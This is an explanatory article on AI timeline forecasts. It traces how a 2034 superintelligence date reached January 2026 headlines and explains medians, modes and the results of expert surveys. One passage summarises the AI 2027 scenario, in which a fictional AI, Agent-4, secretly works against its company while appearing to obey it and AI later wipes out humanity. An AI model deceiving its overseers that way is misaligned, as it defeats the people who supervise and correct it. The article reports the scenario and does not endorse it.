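# Forecasts that AI will surpass human intelligence around 2034, and how such dates are made

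## What a date such as 2034 claims

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Engineers, academics and professional forecasters have published such estimates since at least the 1980s. Around the end of 2025, several fell on or close to 2034, but they were for different levels of ability. One was for AI that can do all of a company's programming, another was for artificial general intelligence, and a third, which newspapers reported in January 2026, was for superintelligence. The third is the best known, but the forecasters whose work it came from have since moved to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every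 cognitive task before 2028.

These forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other two 2034 dates both appear in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the group's forecasting model on 30 December 2025. The date for general intelligence is the output of GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, with every input set to its median value. Kokotajlo produced the date for programming while testing how much his own forecast depended on one assumption. His model starts from the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In the version he preferred and used for his own forecast, he expected the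 time horizon's growth rate to increase. When he assumed a steady exponential rate instead, full automation of coding came five years later, in 2034.

### What counts as surpassing human intelligence

"Surpassing human intelligence" has no agreed meaning, so forecasters predict dates for milestones, which are events defined precisely enough that people could later agree whether they had happened. The first five in the table run roughly from easiest to hardest. The last two come from surveys of AI researchers and don't fit neatly in that order.

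| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI matches people across most cognitive work; definitions vary |
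| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI equals or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could completely take over every occupation |

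The AI Futures Project defines each of its milestones by a test. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a present-day AI project could remove all its human programmers, spend 5% of its computing power on AI coders, and still work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must pass that test and also match the "research taste" of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Top-Expert-Dominating AI must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Superintelligence must outperform the best human at those same jobs by twice the margin by which the best human outperforms the median professional.

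The meaning of "AGI" varies between sources. The Project mostly avoids the term, but its charts use it for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. That is a lower bar, because "most" is less than "virtually all" and an ordinary worker is easier to match than a top expert. AI might even meet it before it could replace the best AI researchers, so AGI's place in the middle of the table is partly a convention.

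HLMI is broader than Top-Expert-Dominating AI because it covers physical work and cost, but it does not require the wide margin that superintelligence does. The AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question was about when occupations would become automatable, which depends on capability alone. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

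Because the milestones are different events, one person can hold a different date for each without contradiction. At the turn of 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Forecasters estimate when the first milestone will arrive separately from how long the later ones will take. With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's model took one year to go from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland told a reader that changing one setting, the rate at which AI improves at research taste, to his own value lengthened this to 1.75 years. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's April revision, expected the Automated Coder a little sooner than Lifland did and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a little later, so which of them has the shorter timeline depends on the milestone.

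The gap can be much wider than that. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many people with late dates doubt the step from automated AI research to general expertise. Progress in other fields may depend on data that nobody can collect quickly, however good the AI researchers are. Tadepalli finds this plausible without having settled the matter. A person who holds that view could accept 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher and still put Top-Expert-Dominating AI decades later. (Tadepalli uses "superintelligence" as shorthand for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the AI Futures Project counts as a lower milestone. Slippage of this kind is common.)

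If one milestone strictly requires another, its median date cannot be the earlier one. In August 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's median was December 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher and November 2028 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which looks like the wrong order. But a month is a trivial difference in forecasts this uncertain. The tests for the two milestones also set different computing limits, so an AI could in principle pass the test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI but fail the other because it needs too much computing power.

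### A forecast is a spread of probability

A forecaster who names one year is usually summarizing a fuller forecast, which gives a probability to each year and leaves some for "much later" and "never". The example below is invented and could apply to any milestone.

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
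| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 83% |
| Later or never | 17% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027, but the forecaster gives the milestone only a 20% chance of arriving that year. The median date, by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, around August if the chance is even across the year. If the probability for the ten years from 2031 is spread evenly, the milestone has a 3% chance of arriving in 2034 but a 65% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

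The mean, or average date, is hardly usable here because it depends too heavily on the latest dates. If the last 17% of the probability all fell in 2100, the mean would be about 2043. If it all fell in 2300 instead, the mean would be about 2077, although the median would still be in 2030 and the forecaster's opinion of the next fifteen years would be the same. If "never" has any probability, no finite mean exists. This is why published forecasts nearly always give medians.

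The mode and median differ because these distributions are lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today, so the early possibilities fall within a few years, while the late ones extend over decades. One of the model's authors, answering a question on the AI Futures Project's blog, added that growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers slows in the model's later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

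In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title for a confident prediction. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to the post *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time of publication, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team member who wrote the post suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that roughly four out of five possible futures would go more slowly.

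Other percentiles work like the median. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance, and the 90th is the date by which they give it a 90% chance. In the table above, the 10th percentile is the middle of 2027 and the 80th is the end of 2039. The 90th is somewhere in the last row, unless the forecaster gives "never" more than a 10% chance, in which case there is no such date.

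Percentile ranges can show disagreement that medians understate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a range in August for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo and Halstead had the same 10th percentile, January 2027, and their medians were fourteen months apart, at November 2027 and January 2029. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and January 2050. Lifland's median was January 2030 and his 90th percentile was October 2070. All three thought very early arrival possible, but they disagreed far more about how late it might be. A forecast can also change while its median stays the same. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the spread on both sides, ending with a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

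Forecasts from computer models can include another kind of date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the median arrival date from the "arrival date with median parameters", which is the model's result when every input is set to its median. The two can differ a lot, even when every input is reasonable. Suppose a milestone requires two stages, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so running the model with median inputs gives two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year. Otherwise the total is at least six years, and the true median is six.

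A modeller's all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the model's result using their own judgement, can differ from both of those outputs. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, it was a year and a half earlier, because the model left out automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

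### What the date takes for granted

Most published dates are also conditional. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they urge the industry to pause. If companies took that advice, the forecast would no longer apply, so it would not have failed. The survey question about HLMI instead assumes that science continues undisrupted. That plainly excludes a war that shuts down research, but it is less clear whether it excludes a law against large training runs.

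The condition attached to a forecast can move its date by years. If the invented forecast above assumes no slowdown, the same person might also see a 20% chance that governments or companies will hold AI back, delaying the milestone until 2041 or later. Every percentage in the first five rows would then shrink by a fifth. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would drop from 53% to about 42%, and the median would move from August 2030 to early 2034. This person could honestly answer 2027, 2030 or 2034, depending on whether the question was about the mode, the conditional median or the unconditional median.

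In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not made clear whether its dates were for the world as it would actually go or for progress at full speed. Its supporting documents implied the first, while some authors had explicitly assumed the second. Since then its forecasts have been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates from before and after August may therefore differ partly because the question changed, and not only because opinions did. The effect is probably small, since some authors were already answering the second question.

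Two dates can be compared only if each comes with five things: its author, day of publication, milestone, statistic and condition. The day is easy to overlook, but Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. The statistic is often missing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear what probability the AI company Anthropic meant by its date, since only some of the company's statements sound like more than 50%. Kokotajlo's 2034 date also lacks a clear statistic. He published it on 30 December 2025, its milestone is the Automated Coder, and its condition is steady exponential growth in time horizons with his other settings unchanged, but he did not say whether 2034 was the median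 of many simulations or the result of one run at median settings.

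## How 2034 became a headline in January 2026

Newspapers printed the 2034 date for superintelligence without most of these details. The date goes back to April 2025, when Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through several generations of AI system, each more capable and harder to supervise than the last. The fourth, Agent-4, works against the company while appearing to obey it. During 2027, AI takes over the company's coding and then its research, and within months becomes superintelligent. In the first ending the team wrote, AI wipes out humanity around 2030. They later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same point.

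The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-played simulations, and on comments from more than 100 people. A story has to put each event in a particular year, even when its writers are unsure which year is right. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland said the team tried to choose what they thought most likely on large questions, such as timing and government involvement. He left open whether that meant the mode or the median. They then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable, such as the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with, which they gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance.

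The scenario found a large audience. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues said of superintelligence's timing only that arrival by the end of the decade was "strikingly plausible". The two forecasting models they published with the story gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an older and stricter version of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's own median for that milestone was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

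On 30 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had. Most of the shift came from fixes to the modelling, and less from new evidence about AI. The earlier modelling had, for instance, overstated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, partly because of a bug. The group published the results in a long post, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo each gave a personal forecast, and on a website where visitors could change the model's settings.

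### Which output gave 2034

News outlets picked up the new model within about a week. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported 2034 as the group's "revised prediction" for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (7 January 2026) described superintelligence as "potentially emerging closer to 2034". The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Washington Post, the business magazine Inc and the Daily Mirror also covered the story.

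The 2034 date for superintelligence most likely came from the website, not the December post. The post mentions 2034 only twice, as GATE's date for AGI and in Kokotajlo's test of steady exponential growth, which concerned the Automated Coder. The website's opening display showed a single run of the model with every input at Lifland's median. On those settings the model reached a superhuman coder in December 2031, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the copy of the post on LessWrong. A commenter there who experimented with the website got 2.7 years from Automated Coder to superintelligence with one of the main settings at 0.90. The Automated Coder is the easier of the two coding milestones, so it should arrive somewhat before December 2031, and adding 2.7 years gives roughly 2034. The group later issued a correction naming four newspapers that had reported the opening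 display, which supports this explanation.

If that is right, 2034 was nobody's median for superintelligence. Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a lower milestone, was January 2035, which he got by subtracting a year and a half from the model's median. On his settings, the model's median for that milestone was therefore about mid-2036, and its median for superintelligence must have been at least as late. A single run at median inputs gave an earlier date because it went quickly from coding to superintelligence. In the median simulation, that step took five years, according to another comment on the LessWrong copy.

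The Independent's account has two further problems. It reports "about a three-year delay" and a new date of 2034 in the same sentence, but three years after 2027 is 2030. The three-year figure seems to come from the group's announcement, where it applied to the automation of coding. The newspaper also presents Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario as his explanation for the revision, but he posted it in November, before the new model was out.

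### What the authors corrected

Later in January the AI Futures Project published a correction listing each newspaper's mistakes. The mistake that most exaggerated the change was comparing two different statistics. The 2027 in the scenario's title was a modal year, and the newspapers compared it with a date from a run at median parameters. The group found this mistake in The Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. It added that the Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The forecasters' medians for AGI had moved by much less than the seven years that "2027" and "2034" suggest. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, about two and a half years. Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half.

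The group conceded that this one was "tricky", since it had not reported its new mode or its old medians prominently. The model's dates had also moved more than its makers' own forecasts. With every input set to Lifland's median, the more aggressive version of the April model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new model gave a date almost five years later. Lifland's own forecast moved less because he had never fully trusted the old model and had already placed his median later than its output. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement that they had lost some trust in the group because of the slip from 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo told another reader that his own shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029", because he and Lifland preferred different settings.

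According to the group, the same four newspapers implied that the website's default display was Kokotajlo's view, although a note at the top left of the site said that the settings were Lifland's. On Kokotajlo's settings, the model put the Automated Coder in 2029 and the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2030. If the site had opened with his numbers, the date in the headlines would probably have been earlier than 2034. The group has since made his settings the default.

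The charge is a little harsh on The Independent, which credited 2034 to the group's modelling and printed Kokotajlo's own date of "around 2030" several paragraphs earlier. But it introduced him as the project's leader explaining the revision and never mentioned Lifland, so readers couldn't tell why the two dates differed.

Finally, the group complained that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied it was once confident of 2027. A year can be the most likely one and still have a low probability. eWeek, which the correction does not mention, made a similar mistake when it wrote that the group had predicted fully autonomous coding would "likely" occur by 2027. It also called 2027 a "central estimate", although both men's medians were later than 2027 when the scenario came out. The Independent correctly described 2027 as the most likely year. However, the group had chosen a title that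 is easy to misread as confidence in 2027.

The new forecasts also covered a wide range of years, which a single date leaves out. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Kokotajlo put the chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 at about 9%.

The group wrote to every publication's contact address. A member of the AI Futures Project reported in the comments on a copy of the correction that only one publication had replied, and it denied any error. Another commenter suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors.

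### The two men's forecasts from 2018 to 2026

The table below combines the history of both men's medians in the correction with figures from the group's later updates. The group labels most of the figures before 2026 "AGI", by which it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but the original statements were about several different milestones. One was transformative AI, which means AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

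| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Human–machine intelligence parity: about 2070 | None on record |
| 2020 | HLMI: about 2050 (early in the year); "point of no return": 2030 (November) | Weakly general AI: 2041 |
| 2021 | AGI: 2029 (August) | Transformative AI: about 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI: 2029 (early in the year), 2027 (December) | Probably transformative AI: about 2050 (July) |
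| November 2023 | Automation of 99% of fully remote jobs: 2027 | No new figure |
| January 2024 | AGI: 2027 | AGI: 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | No new figure | AGI: 2035 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | AGI: 2027 (January), 2028 (February) | AGI: 2032 (December) |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028; superhuman coder: 2028 | AGI: 2031; superhuman coder: 2030 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI: end of 2029 (August) | AGI: 2033 (July) |
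| November 2025 | AGI: 2030 | AGI: 2035 |
| 30 December 2025 | Automated Coder: 2030; Superhuman AI Researcher: 2031 | Automated Coder: mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029; Top-Expert-Dominating AI: December 2030 | Automated Coder: early 2032; Top-Expert-Dominating AI: January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028; Top-Expert-Dominating AI: about mid-2029 | Automated Coder: mid-2030; Top-Expert-Dominating AI: about mid-2033 |
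| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027; Top-Expert-Dominating AI: November 2028 | Automated Coder: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 |

Kokotajlo's medians for 2018 and early 2020 are estimates the group made later from the chances he gave of human-level AI arriving by 2040, which were 30% and then 40%. The April 2026 dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are also approximate, because the AI Futures Project wrote only that both medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half.

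Every median in Kokotajlo's column since November 2020 falls between 2027 and 2031, whatever the milestone, so 2034 was too late to represent his view. In January 2026, it was three years later than his median for matching top experts. It was also too early to represent Lifland's view, because his median for matching top experts was 2035 and the headlines were about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve.

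The two men's forecasts often moved in the same direction, but started from different dates. Lifland's median moved almost thirty years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, while Kokotajlo's moved by no more than two years. Both medians then shifted to later dates during 2025. The newspapers correctly reported that the group had come to expect slower progress, but they were wrong, mainly about how much slower and whose forecast it was.

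The medians fell again in 2026. By April, both men expected the Automated Coder more than a year sooner than they had in January, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they had predicted. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as only slightly shorter, but Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was more than two years earlier than it had been the previous December.

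The November update was a much larger revision, and followed an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities ranging from 35 to 65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, so at least one of them had a median before the start of 2028 and at least one had a later median.

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which, as Axios reported, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The date is a goal rather than a forecast. The group proposed the delay because it expected superintelligence to come sooner if nobody intervened.

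### The same date in October 2026

On 12 October 2026, after the April and August updates, a technology news site repeated the 2034 date. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had "revised his median AGI timeline in January 2026 from 2027 to 2034". Both years are wrong, since his median was 2028 when the scenario came out and, according to the correction, December 2030 in January 2026. By August he had moved it to November 2028, more than five years before the date in the headline.

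The claim had also changed since January, when The Independent reported 2034 as a model's date for superintelligence. Now 2034 was one man's median for AGI. Further down, the article also gives "around 2034" for superintelligence, without explaining why a forecaster would expect both in the same year. Voss cites limits on energy and data centres to explain the delay. The December post partly supports this, since slower growth in computing power and staff accounted for about one of the five years by which the model's coding date had moved. The larger causes were corrections to the model.

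The article discusses test scores from September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released that autumn. Only the article's forecast was out of date, and the group's correction had by then been online for more than eight months.

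## Surveys of AI researchers

The forecasts behind the 2034 headlines came from a few people with a model. AI researchers as a whole have given later dates. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has asked people who publish in leading AI venues nearly the same questions in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and released in September 2026. The researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, as Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

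The previous wave, from October 2023, produced the median forecasts of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour. It had 2,778 respondents, the most of any wave so far. The raw answers are public, so others can check how the organisers turned thousands of replies into a single year.

### How the answers become a date

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts invited everyone whose contact details it could find who had published in the past year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. AI Impacts gave each participant a random subset of the questions; 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labour. For both questions, it asked participants to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury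 service.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for dates in two ways. Half the respondents gave the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until that chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

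Three points do not make a full forecast, so the organisers drew a curve through or near each person's points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at the present and can have a long tail into the future. Two adjustable numbers fix its shape. If a respondent gave probability pᵢ for a date tᵢ years away, and F(tᵢ) is the height of the curve at that date, the computer picked the curve with the smallest value of

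(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

The organisers then averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves for each future year. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, which is the survey's date for HLMI. This is neither the mean nor the median of the dates people gave, and it's possible that nobody named 2047.

### The results since 2016

| Wave | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
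|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. The organisers tested whether the drop could be due to chance differences in who responded and found that very unlikely. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved less, from 2029 to 2027. For full automation of labour, the equivalent year in the 2023 survey was 2037.

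The organisers also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and these forecasts changed less consistently. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average change of one year. Eighteen of the tasks were first included in 2016, and for 15 of those the later forecasts were further away than the original ones. Researchers had come to expect an earlier date for machines that can do everything but later dates for many of the tasks those machines would have to do, and the two changes are hard to reconcile.

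Individual researchers' forecasts can change a lot even when the overall forecast looks steady. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, much the same as in 2016. But some participants had also answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year shift in three years was about as large as the well-known 2023 shift toward earlier dates.

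Before AI Impacts began its series, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median answer put an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" at around 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than AI Impacts' definition of doing every task better and more cheaply. Their result is close to 2047, but the two aren't directly comparable because the definitions differ.

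### How much the arithmetic matters

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers, varying each step of the calculation. AI Impacts posted the work on its website and recommended it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Many of the individual curves fit badly, but when Adamczewski replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, the average barely moved. A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three, and respondents never saw the curves the organisers fitted to their answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He partly blamed the use of the sum of squares, which treats an error of five percentage points near 50% the same as one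 near certainty, where it changes the odds far more.

The method of averaging matters much more. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 2%, 5% and 80% chance of arriving by 2034. The mean is 29% and the median is 5%. If they give it a 30%, 95% and 100% chance of arriving by 2100, the mean is 75% and the median is 95%. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined. The median starts below the mean because a minority expects early arrival, and ends above it because a different minority expects the milestone very late or never. He used the median in his summary, mostly for convenience, and has "very low" confidence that it is better than the mean.

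Averaging years instead of probabilities would be worse. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave a median of 50 years until HLMI would be 90% likely. The mean of the same answers was about 457,000 years, because a few people entered extremely large numbers.

His other large change was to treat HLMI and full automation of labour as two wordings of one question and combine the answers, giving each wording equal weight. The first two rows below use the organisers' method. When he recalculated the date for full automation with that method, he got 2110 instead of the published 2116.

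| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the questions. When Adamczewski kept them separate, his methods gave middle dates very similar to the published ones. Using the median mainly brings the early and late dates closer together, so the combined forecast spans 55 years between its 20% and 80% points, compared with 79 for HLMI alone and nearly 800 for full automation.

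None of these curves shows how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. On full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, the answers form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so few respondents gave an answer close to the average. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs shows how precisely the organisers know the average, not how far respondents agree. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve rather than only the year for 50%.

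### What the 2023 answers imply for 2034

The published 10% and 50% points allow a rough estimate for 2034, assuming that from the end of 2023 HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. That yearly chance must be about 2.85% for the total to reach 50% after 24 years, at the end of 2047. The chance of arrival within n years is then 1 − 0.9715ⁿ. This gives 11% after four years, at the end of 2027, which is close to the survey's 10%, and about 27% after 11 years, at the end of 2034.

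This is an illustration, not the survey's own fit. It also matches the 20% point in 2031, but it later rises too fast, reaching 80% around 2079, compared with 2110 for the organisers' curve. The real average includes people who think HLMI is centuries away, and their low estimates keep it down long after the others' curves have approached 100%.

The same calculation for full automation of labour gives a yearly chance of only 0.74%, which fits both published points for that question and implies a chance of about 8% by the end of 2034. The researchers' 2023 answers therefore imply a chance of roughly one in four or one in twelve that machines will outdo people at everything by then, depending on which question the researchers were asked.

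Respondents expected superintelligence to come later still. Asked to suppose that HLMI existed, they gave a median 10% chance of AI "vastly better than humans across all professions" within two years, and 60% within thirty. That is far slower than on Kokotajlo's settings, where superintelligence follows automated coding by a single year. A respondent could therefore accept an early date for HLMI and still find 2034 implausible for superintelligence.

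### One event, two dates

The most obvious problem with these forecasts is the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they should be able to take over every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the date for full automation was more than sixty years later in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Mostly different people answered the two questions, so few respondents contradicted themselves, but a researcher's date seems to depend heavily on which question they were asked.

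Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the reason. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The questions about occupations also led up to the final answer more slowly, first asking for dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asking respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Respondents who had just pictured the hardest case may have been more inclined to answer in centuries, whereas "every task" is abstract enough to read without picturing hard cases.

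Another result slightly favours the earlier date. The organisers asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labour when respondents were asked directly. However, reaching human level in one research area is easier than in all of them, so 19 years is closer to a lower limit than to a third estimate of the same event.

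Forecasts also depend heavily on whether respondents are given fixed probabilities and asked for years, or given fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 for respondents given probabilities and 2057 for those given years. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The question about retail salespeople showed the same effect. Among respondents given years, the median chance of automation by 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year with a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier.

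The organisers accept all of this and have kept both versions in every wave so that readers can see the effect. They also point out, fairly, that even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, so wording cannot explain why the date moved. Because the questions stayed almost identical, a change between waves is better evidence than any single date. But it does not show whether 2040, 2057 or 2116 best reflects what researchers believed in 2023. Adamczewski considers the possibility that they had no settled opinion.

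Most readers hear only about HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts contributed to this when it announced the 2022 results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. It led with 2059 for HLMI (later corrected by a year) and admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving out the answers about full automation of labour.

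### Who answers, and what they know

An 85% refusal rate would bias the results if the people who declined had different views from those who answered. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this one may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can do. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal for such a large expert survey, and that a similar survey by another team got 4%. AI Impacts paid respondents $50, sent repeated reminders and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

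The organisers also compared the people who replied with those who did not. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. These checks make a large distortion unlikely, though they can't rule out a difference of opinion between the two groups that is unrelated to sex, country or career.

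The choice of whom to survey could also bias the results, because AI Impacts invites only people who publish. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected the most capable systems for coding and research to be increasingly reserved for internal use. If company staff publish less as their work becomes more secret, surveys of published researchers will over-represent people who have not seen the newest systems. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate the size of any such effect, and company staff may also be too confident in their own products.

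Building AI and forecasting it are different skills. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. They add that when answers vary this widely, most of them must be far from the truth. Sarma and colleagues think the most important limitation is that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can tell whose probabilities to trust. Only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The organisers offer this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. It is good evidence of that, but it also means that most of the dates were probably worked out on the spot.

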